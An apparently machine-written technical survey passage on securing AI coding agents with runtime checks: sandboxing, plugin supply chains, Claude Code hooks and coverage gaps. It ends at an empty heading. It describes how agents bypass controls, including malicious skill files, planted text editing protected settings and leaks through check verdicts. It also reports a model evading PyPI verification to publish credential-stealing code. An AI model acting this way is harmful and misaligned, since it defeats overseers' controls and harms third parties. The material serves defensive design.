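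According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, epochs slow a module by about 10%, and fuel slows it more. But fuel is predictable, because a module with the same input and budget always stops at the same instruction. With epochs, the same check could finish on an idle machine and run out of time on a busy one. An owner investigating a missing verdict could reproduce the failure with fuel but perhaps not with epochs.

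Fuel does not measure time, though. The security company Zellic audited Radix, a cryptocurrency platform that limits WebAssembly programs with a similar budget. Zellic's *Gas-accounting discrepancy for infinite loops* reports that an empty loop ran for about 5.2 seconds on a budget meant to last about one second, because the accounting code inefficiently called a separate function on every repetition. Fuel also doesn't cover ordinary time spent in the host's own functions, according to the documentation for Crabbox, a project that uses Wasmtime's fuel counter. The cap check would use almost no fuel while waiting for a slow lookup of the day's total. A host that needs a verdict within a fixed time therefore also needs a clock-based time limit that covers its own functions.

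### Envoy's WebAssembly filters

Envoy is a proxy, a program that passes network traffic between other programs. Companies can add filters to inspect or change that traffic, much as they add policy modules to the gateways between agents and tools. According to Envoy's *Wasm*, these filters can be WebAssembly modules. Each Envoy worker thread has its own copy of the module, with separate memory, so a fault in one copy can't corrupt another.

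The filter runs on the same thread that handles the traffic. If it needs something slow, such as a reply from another server, it hands the work to Envoy, which calls the filter again when the result is ready. A filter stuck in a loop would hold up the thread. Envoy's settings reference, *Wasm (proto)*, lists options for what to do after a filter crashes but none for limiting how long it may run.

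A filter can read only the Envoy environment variables that an administrator names. The administrator can also list the functions a filter may call, but Envoy does not yet support restricting the inputs to those functions. Some functions affect Envoy itself. For example, one makes Envoy choose a request's destination again, so a filter that can call it can do more than return a verdict.

Several settings trade isolation for speed or memory:

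- Two filters from the same module can share one copy of it. This uses less memory but lets them share data, and a fatal error then affects both. Proxy-Wasm's *WebAssembly in Envoy*, an early design document, describes the choice as one between start-up time and resource use on one side and isolation and security on the other.
- A module may include code that its author has already compiled for the processor. Envoy does not verify this code, and warns administrators to accept it only from trusted sources.
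- With the "Null VM" option, the filter becomes ordinary code inside Envoy, with no sandbox at all.

Envoy's settings reference describes the security of its WebAssembly feature as "unknown" and recommends the feature only where the systems on both sides of the proxy are trusted. An older version of Envoy's *Threat model* assumes that the WebAssembly code is trustworthy too. In practice, Envoy therefore offers the sandbox as protection against a careless author, and a company that used it to run a stranger's check would be going beyond what Envoy's developers promise.

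### Granting powers by name

A sandbox needs someone to list what each check may do. Zheng, Yu and colleagues built bpftime, a system for adding eBPF programs to ordinary applications, around such a list. Their *extension interface model* requires a named grant for every resource an extension might use, including host variables, functions the host offers, memory and computing time.

The application's developers and its operator each write part of the specification. The developers list the hooks, the variables an extension could read or write, and the functions it could call, with conditions on the functions' inputs and results. The operator then chooses which of these permissions to grant at each hook. In the paper's Nginx example, a monitoring extension may read the incoming request and the Nginx process ID, get the time, and run a finite number of instructions. A firewall extension may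 read the request and set the return value, which lets it refuse the request. The operator can change these permissions without changing Nginx.

In the invoice example, the monitor's developers might offer access to payments, daily totals, the supplier list and outgoing email. The company could let the cap check read only the proposed payment and the daily total. The check then couldn't read email or edit the supplier list, even if the payments vendor wanted it to.

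bpftime enforces most grants before loading, using the eBPF verifier, so the permitted operations need no checks while they run. This makes it fast. With security and tracing functions added, Nginx handled 2% fewer requests under bpftime, compared with 12% fewer under WebAssembly and 11% fewer under Lua. A hook that nobody uses costs nothing, because bpftime inserts the call only when someone loads an extension there. Calling an extension takes about 190 nanoseconds, compared with about 2,560 for the Linux kernel's own way of attaching eBPF programs to applications.

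bpftime also protects the extension from the host. An attacker who has found a bug in Nginx may want to disable its firewall. bpftime uses a feature of Intel processors that locks the extension's memory while the application's own code is running. Attackers can get around this kind of lock through system calls. Zheng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that bpftime has this weakness, and say that it could adopt an existing defence that filters those calls.

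In bpftime, a bug in the eBPF verifier could let an extension exceed the powers it was granted. The design also supports only one extension per hook, so an owner with several checks has to write a program that calls each in turn. It assumes that extension authors may make mistakes but are not malicious, and that the person who grants the powers makes no mistakes. If the company accidentally lets the cap check write to the supplier list, bpftime will allow the check to do so.

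### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, crashed more than 8 million Windows devices (CRN, *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*). Part of Falcon is a driver that runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can see new processes and file changes across the whole system, block malicious ones, and start before ordinary programs do. But a memory error that would end an ordinary program can stop the whole machine if it happens in the kernel.

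CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The driver contains an interpreter that compares activity on the machine with detection rules, which CrowdStrike sends out as data files. In February 2024, the company added a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the driver supplied the interpreter with only 20 values.

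The mismatch did no harm for five months. Every rule of this type, including those in the tests, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real condition in that field. The company's validator checked the rules against the definition, which specified 21 values, and approved them. When Windows next reported activity of this kind, the interpreter looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20. It treated whatever came after the list as a memory address, tried to read from that address, and crashed Windows.

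CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Windows product through Microsoft's certification programme, which tests it with the rule files current at the time. Rule files released later are loaded by a driver that has already been certified. CrowdStrike stresses that these files are configuration data, not code, but the data still triggered a fault in the code that read it. The same can happen in an AI monitor that runs a vendor's rules through its own interpreter. Accepting only rules, not programs, makes the vendor's part simpler, but the interpreter still has to withstand any rule it receives.

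CrowdStrike fixed the fault at several points. The interpreter now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the driver supplies all 21 values. The company's build tools compare the number of fields in each definition with the number of values the driver provides. New tests put a real condition in every field, and every new rule goes through extra testing before release. CrowdStrike now sends updates to a small group of machines first and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

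If the interpreter had run in a separate process, the bad read would probably have ended that process and left Windows running, though without part of its protection. In a WebAssembly sandbox, the read would have stayed within the module's memory or stopped the module. If it had stayed within the memory, the interpreter might have compared the rule with the wrong text and returned a wrong verdict. That would be far less disruptive than a crash, but harder to notice because there would be no sign of a fault.

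### What Microsoft has changed

Four months after the outage, Microsoft launched a programme to make Windows more resilient. CIO Dive reports that Microsoft promised to require security vendors to release updates gradually and to develop ways for their products to run outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the resulting platform for July 2025. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

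This platform lets a security product run as an ordinary program, receive event reports from Windows and send back instructions on what to block. The first release covers areas including files, processes and the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings). If a vendor's program or rule causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms designed to restore the system.

Vendors are only beginning to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use it by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests it will keep its own driver for now. A customer who installs the new version may therefore still have third-party code in the kernel.

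*WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), an independent analysis of the platform's code, found that Microsoft's own kernel driver does the blocking. The driver has no built-in detections. Vendors' programs compile their rules outside the kernel and upload them to the driver, which applies them to 45 types of event. The driver can stop a program from starting or make a file operation fail.

So an interpreter in the kernel still reads rules from outsiders, as Falcon's did. But Microsoft maintains this interpreter for all the vendors, so each vendor needs less kernel code of its own. It is also written in Rust, which normally checks that a program stays within the bounds of a list, a check that CrowdStrike's C++ interpreter lacked. However, a serious mistake in Microsoft's driver could affect the customers of every vendor that uses it.

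### What still gets through

A sandbox can withhold data from a check only if the check doesn't need it. The cap check needs an account number and an amount, but even in the tightest sandbox, the leaked-data check needs the full text of each outgoing email.

Many hosts also supply data that no check needs, such as the environment variables that Claude Code's command handlers inherit. Claude Code always removes certain telemetry settings, and it removes Anthropic credentials in sessions configured for US health-privacy rules. Users can turn on a setting that removes more variables. Envoy takes the safer approach of passing on only the variables an administrator has listed. For checks that run on web servers, Anthropic lets owners restrict which addresses Claude Code may contact and which environment variables it may put in the request headers. These restrictions don't control what a recipient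 does with the data.

Running a check on the vendor's server protects the host's memory but gives the company less control over its data. If the security vendor instead supplied the leaked-data check as a WebAssembly module with no network function, the company could keep the emails on its own machine. But the vendor would have to hand over its detection software, and a check that depends on a large language model might need more computing power than the company has.

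Even without a network connection, a check can leak information through its answers. If it can return only one of four verdicts, each answer carries at most two bits. A sixteen-digit account number contains about 53 bits, so a malicious check would need at least 27 answers to reveal one, and someone outside the sandbox would have to observe them. A check that can also return a written reason has no comparable limit, because it can copy anything it has read into that reason.

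The verdict itself has the same force wherever the check runs. Even in a sandbox, a faulty cap check could block every genuine invoice.

The text a check returns can influence the agent more widely. Claude Code shows the model a check's reason for a denial, but at most hooks it sends the check's ordinary printed output only to a log. The exceptions include the hooks for starting a session, submitting a prompt and changing the model, where Claude Code adds a check's plain-text output to the model's context. Running the check in a container would not change this, because Claude Code itself passes the text on.

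A less obvious way for a check to influence the agent is through the hook that runs before Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary. Text the check prints there becomes part of the instructions for writing the summary. A careless or malicious check could cause the summary to leave out the user's request not to pay a disputed invoice. The agent might then propose the payment, and the base check would let it through if the supplier was on the approved list.

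## Who may install, update or switch off a check?

A check protects the company only while the host is running it. Keeping the leaked-data check in a tight sandbox and always applying the strictest verdict won't help the invoice company if the agent can delete the check from the settings, or if someone with the security vendor's stolen password can replace it with a version that returns "no opinion" on every email. Whoever controls the list of checks can loosen enforcement without overriding any verdict.

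The table follows a check through its life, with the main controls at each stage and a way they can fail.

| Stage | Control | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The vendor's account at a registry | A thief publishes under the vendor's name |
| Review | Automated screening, sometimes a human reader | The plugin loads other software after review |
| Pinning | A catalogue entry that names one exact version | The check calls a server that changes later |
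| Installation | A comparison with the pinned version, and the owner's consent | The host skips the comparison or runs the code before asking |
| Update | A new review and a new pin | Automatic updates bring in code nobody has reviewed |
| Removal | Settings that only the owner can change, and a record of installations | Hooks remain after the user uninstalls the package |

### Publication and review

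A security company's name on a plugin is weak evidence that the company published it, because an attacker can steal the company's publishing credentials. According to Pillar Security, an attacking AI agent broke into the build pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, stole marketplace credentials and published a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. The extension started AI coding agents on users' machines in their most permissive modes, with instructions to collect secret keys.

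Registries may not be able to verify that a publisher is a person. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test whose isolation had failed, Claude Mythos 5 worked around the email and phone verification at PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and published a package that stole credentials. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner.

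Reviewing submissions catches some problems that account controls miss. Anthropic opened a directory of Claude Code plugins in May 2026. It screens every submission automatically and gives an "Anthropic Verified" badge to plugins that pass a stricter human review, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026). Anthropic warns that listed plugins may load third-party software it has not verified.

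Plugins can also contain skills, which are files of instructions for the model. Red Hat (2026) describes skills as the one part of a plugin with no automated defence, because malicious instructions can be ordinary prose. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a test of 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on another agent, Qwen Code.

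These rates measure what happens once a bad skill is in place, not how often users encounter one. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 640. The true number is probably higher, since the analysts could confirm only the attacks they recognised. Snyk separately found a critical problem in about 13% of skills, but its count included careless mistakes such as exposed passwords.

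### What a pin fixes in place

Git, the system most developers use to store code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents. A marketplace can list in its catalogue the hash of the plugin commit that reviewers read. The agent should then install exactly that code, whatever the author publishes later.

A pin covers only the files in the repository. Red Hat points out that if a plugin connects to an MCP server, the server's operator can change its responses without a new commit or review. The same applies to any check that runs on a vendor's server. The invoice company could pin the settings entry that contains the server's address, but the security vendor could still replace the detection software on that server.

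Pinning a check also preserves its old mistakes. In *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, Rapoport (2026) examined seven weeks of Codex releases and found security fixes that OpenAI had described only in release notes and the linked code changes. Rapoport warns that users who stay on an older version keep the flaws and receive no advisory about them. A pinned check has the same problem, so someone has to watch for fixes, review them and move the pin.

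### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, the security company Air Security reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Names in Git can be ambiguous, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version, according to The Next Web's *A single git trick beat the safety lock* (2026).

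Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the substitution could also reach people who had installed a harmless version earlier. Air Security calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. But the attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository gets a new owner.

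The fix takes one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent compares the commit it actually has with the pin and stops if they differ. Air Security's *Plugin4Shell* argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent does the fetching. A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects the ambiguous names, but this would exclude other hosts the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI. Air Security sells its own plugin marketplace, so it benefits from doubts about others, but its argument follows from the fact that the agent has to make the comparison.

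The vendors' public records support only part of the account. OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". Air Security reports that Claude Code 2.1.179 contains Anthropic's fix and that Anthropic confirmed this, but the release notes don't mention the fix. Digital Matters found no fix for Copilot as of 27 September. Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and does not plan to fix it.

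Digital Matters also found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. An administrator who updated Claude Code only in response to security notices would have had no reason to install this fix.

The flaw resembles the rewriting problem, in which a base check approves one payment and the harness makes another. In the invoice example, the company could review the leaked-data check carefully and still run a different program with the same name and version. The host has to verify the files it is about to run, because it may request the right check and receive the wrong files.

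### When opening a folder installs a check

Coding agents can read settings from the folder they are working in, so a team can share its checks along with its code. But a stranger's repository can also contain hooks, and a developer who opens it to look around may install them by accident. To prevent this, Claude Code has a control called workspace trust, which prompts the user to decide whether to trust a folder before Claude Code runs commands from it.

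In several cases, an agent used a repository's files before the user had made that decision:

- In Claude Code, a repository's commands could run before the user accepted the trust prompt, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-21852*. AgentGuard's *Claude Code RCE + API token exfiltration via project files* credits Check Point Research with finding this flaw and a related one that exposed access keys. Anthropic has fixed both.
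- Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on an unchecked Git file when deciding whether a folder was trusted. A malicious repository could use that file to bypass the prompt, according to NixOS's *Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog bypass*.
- Codex, up to version 0.23.0, loaded a project's configuration without asking, including commands that ran immediately. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) describes the flaw.

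Other flaws were in the way agents handle Git. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one, which OpenAI has since fixed, that could let an attacker run code when a user opened a malicious folder in Codex. The same month, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that could let a repository's Git configuration run commands in seven agents. Four had no fix at publication.

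Even with a trust prompt that works, a developer who wants to work on the code has to accept or reject the whole folder, and a colleague's next commit can add a hook that wasn't there when the developer answered. In automated runs, nobody is present to answer the prompt. Google changed how Gemini CLI handles trust in such runs after researchers reported a flaw with the maximum severity score, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

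Two other flaws in Claude Code let the monitored side change the list of checks. According to NixOS, before version 2.0.57, planted text could lead the agent to bypass the write protection on Claude Code's settings folder and edit files there without the user's confirmation. GitLab describes the second flaw, which let malicious code inside Claude Code's sandbox create a settings file containing hooks that ran outside the sandbox when the user restarted Claude Code. Anthropic fixed both flaws. They are particularly serious for a monitor's owner because an agent that can edit the list could remove the checks meant to restrain it.

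### Claude Code's managed settings

Claude Code lets an organisation install hooks that its users cannot remove or turn off. Hooks can come from managed settings, which the organisation controls, or from user, project and local settings. Claude Code merges the hooks from all these levels, so a project can add its own hooks but cannot remove the organisation's. The `disableAllHooks` setting turns hooks off, but it affects managed hooks only if it is set in the managed settings.

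If the invoice company puts the leaked-data check in its managed settings, an employee or a downloaded repository can't remove it through lower-level settings. But merging does not make every added check safe, because an added check can still return "allow" and skip the default permission prompt.

An administrator can turn on `allowManagedHooksOnly` so that only the organisation's hooks run, including those from plugins that the managed settings force on. The setting also restricts other ways to run outside code. Users can normally choose the command that produces their status line, but with this setting on, Claude Code accepts that command only from managed settings. It also disables plugins that come from a command, even those the organisation has forced on, unless the administrator explicitly permits such sources.

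Anthropic documents that once any settings level defines a list of web addresses that HTTP checks may use, the list applies to every HTTP check, including managed ones. Administrators who rely on a managed HTTP check should therefore add its address to the list themselves.

Managed settings can also come from more than one place, such as Anthropic's server, a device-management system or a file on the machine. By default, in cloud sessions on a company's own machines, Claude Code ignores the hooks in the managed file if the server or the device-management system supplies managed settings. If an administrator splits the company's checks between the file and the server, the ones in the file may not run.

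ClaudeKit, a third-party guide to Claude Code releases, describes a fault in which Claude Code only partly enforced managed permission rules that arrived while it was starting up. Version 2.1.163 fixed this, and ClaudeKit advises anyone who saw partial enforcement to test again after updating. The same release lets administrators set minimum and maximum versions of Claude Code and block versions outside that range from starting. For instance, a minimum of 2.1.179 would keep staff from running a version without the reported Plugin4Shell fix.

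Skills and plugins can add many hooks at once. For each event, Claude Code runs at most twelve prompt and agent hooks at a time and starts the rest as others finish. This limits the load on the machine but not the number of hooks, and each hook's time limit starts only when the hook does. A plugin with a hundred slow model-based checks could therefore delay a tool call for much longer than any single hook's time limit.

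### Removing a check completely

Uninstalling a plugin may not remove everything it added. Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads through software packages, has added hooks to Claude Code's settings so that it runs whenever a session starts. The settings file is outside the package, so the hooks can remain after the package is uninstalled. A milder version of this problem can occur when a plugin and a settings file contain the same handler. Claude Code treats the two copies as separate, so deleting one leaves the other running.

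An organisation also has to know where a bad check is installed. JFrog sells companies a registry that controls who can install which plugins and records every machine that fetched a given version. According to JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*, a company can search those records when a vulnerability appears. The records would not include hooks that malware wrote directly into a settings file, so administrators would have to inspect those files too.

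### What a signature establishes

A vendor can sign a check by using a secret key to calculate a short code, called a signature, from the check's files. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files haven't changed since someone with the secret key signed them. The signature doesn't show that the vendor still controls the key, that the check is harmless or that anyone has reviewed it.

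A signature check confirms that a plugin was signed with the security vendor's key, whereas a verified pin confirms that its files match the reviewed commit. If a thief takes only the vendor's repository, the signature check will reject an altered plugin because the thief can't sign it. If the thief also takes the signing key, the altered plugin will pass the signature check. A host that compares the files with the pin will reject it in both cases.

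However, the company can't use a pin to check whether a new version comes from the same vendor as the old one. It could therefore use the signature to decide whether an update is worth reviewing, and the pin to make sure it installs the version it reviewed.

Neither method covers what a signed program loads later. Microsoft had already certified the driver that loaded CrowdStrike's faulty rule files, and a signed plugin can likewise contact a server whose responses are unsigned.

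### Who is shut out, and who answers for a bad check

Central control makes it harder for a careless employee or a hostile repository to change the list of checks. It also prevents employees from making enforcement stricter on their own. Under `allowManagedHooksOnly`, a developer who writes a script to protect the live database can't use it until an administrator adopts it. Small vendors may find it harder than large ones to get through a company's approval process. If a marketplace accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub, authors who use other hosts would have to move their plugins there.

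Plugins are also becoming easier to distribute. In August 2026, according to Vaughan, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Cursor's developer Anysphere published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packaging skills and MCP server settings. The format lets small developers reach users of several products without writing a separate version for each, but it could spread malicious or faulty plugins more widely.

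Responsibility for a bad plugin often falls on whoever installed it. OpenClaw's developers treat installed plugins as trusted code, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), so a plugin that runs commands is doing something the design allows. Anthropic's warning about its directory also leaves much of the judgement to the user. If the leaked-data check is malicious, the invoice company may have a claim against the security vendor, but it can't assume the marketplace or the host's developer will accept responsibility.

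Central control makes it clearer who has to act when a check goes wrong, because an administrator chose the check and can withdraw it. But a bad choice also does more damage. If a managed check wrongly denies every tool call, work stops across the organisation, and honest users can't turn the check off because it is protected against malicious ones. An administrator therefore needs to be reachable whenever the agents are running.

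Central control is easier to justify for removing checks than for adding them. If an employee adds a check that can only deny a call or return no decision, the company's rules stay in force, but an employee who removes a company check may remove those rules too. Claude Code's merged settings come close to letting employees add such checks without removing the company's, but an employee's check can also approve and rewrite calls.

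## Which actions does an added check see, and which rules can it enforce?

A check can judge only the actions that reach its hook. Even if the invoice company sandboxed the spending cap, protected it in managed settings and always applied the strictest verdict, the cap would not stop a payment that a script sent straight to the bank. What a check can enforce therefore depends on its coverage, the share of the agent's possible actions on which the host consults it. Even with complete coverage, a check that decides before each action cannot enforce some rules, such as "every payment is eventually confirmed".

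### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. The most familiar is a tool call that the harness sends over the network to a tool server. The harness may also start a tool server on the same machine and communicate with it through a pipe, or run a shell command. A script can open its own network connection, and a command can leave a process running after the tool call has ended. They compiled the list from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models, and have not proved it complete.

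They then worked out which paths a control would check from each of eight placements. The table leaves out paths where the answer depends on the setup, such as whether a sub-agent inherits its parent's checks.

| Where the control sits | Paths it always checks | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | Full content of each tool call that passes through |
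| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | Full content of each tool call that passes through |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | Full content of each tool call that passes through |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Permission system and a gateway | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context and the request as sent |
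| Policy engine inside the harness's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Only a check in the kernel covers these five kinds of action: operations that the harness's own code performs directly, requests that go through another program on the same machine, jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, processes that outlive their tool call, and requests that a tool server sends back into the harness. None of these crosses a gateway or the point where the harness dispatches tool calls, so adding a gateway to the permission system gives the owner more information about each call but covers no additional kinds of action.

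Toyoda and colleagues list Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools among the direct operations that escape. This is debatable, because Claude Code runs its PreToolUse checks before calls to all three. These checks can evaluate the requested change, though they don't observe the file operation itself.

Kernel records cover more actions than a gateway does, but they give a check less information about each one. A gateway receives the whole payment call, so the cap check can read the account number and the $4,200. A kernel record of the same payment shows a process connecting to a network address but not the content, so the cap check would have no amount to add up. However, the kernel record would also include a script's direct connection to the bank, which a tool gateway would miss. It also includes unrelated programs on the machine, which the owner has to filter out. Of the products the researchers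 classified, gateways were the largest group, and only one product worked in the kernel.

### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, which runs a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so the actions are the same in every run. The tool first sends an action that the control must refuse, and starts measuring only after the control refuses it. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would appear to have missed actions.

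A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel, and guardscope compares this record with the control's own log to sort each action into one of three groups. An action is *checked* if the control examined it, *bypassed* if it avoided the control and took effect, and *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a blocked network, stopped it.

With Microsoft's toolkit as the gateway and the harness's permission system switched on, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to credentials, took effect unchecked.

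For the kernel placement, the researchers used *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the other controls had missed, and killed one of them, a new process. It missed all seven tool calls, and also one network message because of a known gap in its hooks. Together, ActPlane and the other controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers. The run also shows that a product in the kernel covers only the paths its own hooks cover, which can be far fewer than the 13 in the table. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

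The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other eleven come from analysis alone. guardscope also doesn't measure whether a control's decisions are right. A badly written policy that allowed all payments would still count as checking them.

### ActPlane's evidence for enforcement in the kernel

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane for the rules that developers write in instruction files for coding agents, such as "run the tests before committing". They collected 1,361 rules from these files in 64 popular projects. About 16% of the rules depended on more than one event, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. A check that receives only the commit command can't tell whether the tests have passed since the last edit.

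ActPlane labels processes, files and network connections. Labels spread when, for example, a process starts another process or reads a labelled file. If the agent writes a script that makes the commit, the script's process inherits the agent's label, so the rule still applies. An agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents but can't weaken the rules it inherits, as with Landlock's layers.

To compare ActPlane with other controls, the researchers took 38 rules and had an AI agent produce five realistic work histories for each. Two histories complied with the rule, and the other three violated it directly, through a script, or through a file whose purpose looked harmless. A result counted as correct if an agent that followed the rule could finish its work, or if an agent that broke the rule went back to following it after the control intervened.

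| Control | Correct results, of 190 |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls, as in a typical hook script | 45.3% |
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% |
| Tracking of data between tool calls | 48.9% |
| ActPlane | 75.8% |

The controls did about equally well on direct violations, but the three that work on tool calls got almost nothing right on hidden ones. Zheng and colleagues designed the test around indirect paths because existing benchmarks lacked them, so the gap shows what tool-call checks can miss but doesn't measure how often real agents take such paths.

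In a second test, on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 without ActPlane. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). In the 28 it missed, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file, or inside another service, such as an upload or a database change. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It added 1.9% to the running time of a replay of an agent's work and at most 8.4% to that of a demanding software build.

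The misses matter for the invoice company because its payments happen inside the bank's systems and any leaks would be in the text of emails. Kernel enforcement would help if the assistant could also run scripts, but it could not replace the two vendors' checks at the tool call. Even for scripts, a rule that names one program doesn't cover a different program that does the same job.

### Checks that Claude Code never consults

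An owner can lose coverage even when the agent behaves normally. Anthropic documents several configuration errors that prevent Claude Code from running an installed check on the actions it was meant for. In each case, Claude Code's hooks are working as described.

| What the owner installed | What goes unchecked | Documented remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the Read tool, to protect certain files | Files the user mentions with "@", because Claude Code inserts their text while building the prompt, without a tool call | A deny rule for those files, or a setting that turns off the insertion |
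| A check on Bash, on Windows without Git Bash | All shell commands, because the agent uses the PowerShell tool | Name both tools |
| A check on `mcp__memory`, to cover every tool on that server | All the server's tools, because Claude Code looks for one with exactly that name | Add `.*` to the name |
| A check on an MCP server's usual name, when the server comes with a plugin | All the server's tools, because their full names include the plugin's | Use the full name |
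| A check on the Skill tool | Skills that the user starts by typing their names | A check at the hook for typed commands |
| A check on Edit and Write | Shell commands that change the same files | A hook that watches the file, though it runs after the change and can't block it |

A limit on the number of hooks can have the same effect. Skills from one source, such as a plugin, can together register at most 1,024 hooks in a session, and a skill that would exceed the limit runs without any of its hooks.

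None of these faults counts as a failed check, so setting `onFailure` to block does not help. A check with one of the faults in the table still appears in Claude Code's list of installed hooks, although the hooks of a skill that went past the limit do not. An owner can find the fault by trying the forbidden action in every way a user or agent might, including mentioning a protected file with "@".

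### What a check can enforce before each action

Suppose every payment does reach the cap check. Ray asks which rules a gate could then enforce, where a gate is a check that allows or blocks each action before it happens. The gate must never let the rule be broken, and it must never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can do both exactly when the rule meets two conditions:

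- Every violation shows at a definite step, after which nothing the agent does could put it right.
- The gate's memory can track whether the next action would be such a step.

If both conditions hold, the gate keeps its record up to date and blocks exactly the actions that would break the rule. The first condition is necessary because a run could otherwise break the rule without breaking it at any definite step. At every point in such a run, the actions so far are also the start of some run that obeys the rule. The gate can't distinguish the two runs and must not interfere with the one that obeys the rule, so it allows every action and therefore the whole violation.

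A daily cap meets both conditions, because the running total shows which payment would exceed the cap. A blocked payment doesn't count towards the total. If the supplier has already received $7,000 of the $10,000 cap and the gate refuses the $4,200 invoice, it can still allow $3,000 later that day. The total resets to zero each day. The date has to come from a clock the company trusts, because an agent that could supply the date could also reset the total.

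The theorem assumes that Ray's gate decides on every action, but a real check adds up only the payments that reach its hook. If a script had paid the supplier another $2,000 directly, the gate's total would be too low, and it could allow a payment that broke the cap.

The rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the first condition because no step definitely breaks it. The confirmation could always still come. The gate has to allow the payment, since a later confirmation would satisfy the rule, but it can't take the money back if the confirmation never comes. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a gate has to decide immediately. Letting the gate rewrite actions doesn't expand the set of rules it can enforce.

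The company could replace the rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The new rule is weaker because the last payment might never be confirmed, but the gate can block the next payment at a definite step.

Many current checks have less memory than the theorem allows. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary per-call guardrails judge the pending call without considering earlier ones, so they can't enforce a daily cap on their own.

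More memory also makes rules harder to analyse. Ray proves that no program can always tell whether a rule will ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, and can test whether each is zero. Caps, rate limits and "send nothing after the user withdraws access" fit a simpler language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Software can always tell whether a rule in the simpler language will ever block anything, so a company that accepted a vendor's rules in that language could detect any that never would.

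The theorem assumes that the facts about each action are correct, so its guarantee does not cover the leaked-data check, whose model may misjudge an email.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) estimates how many practical rules ordinary code can enforce. The researchers examined 126 requirements for an airline and customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged 93 (74%) enforceable. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. The 33 that code could not enforce included rules about tone, about not inventing information, and about what counts as an explicit request. The enforceable share was highest for the car assistant, at 17 of 18, and lowest for the medical one, at 34 of 57. An AI model wrote the medical requirements, so they may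 not match what a hospital would ask for. The researchers also chose benchmarks that state their rules precisely, which most benchmarks do not, so 74% is probably too high for the vaguer policies that many companies have.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

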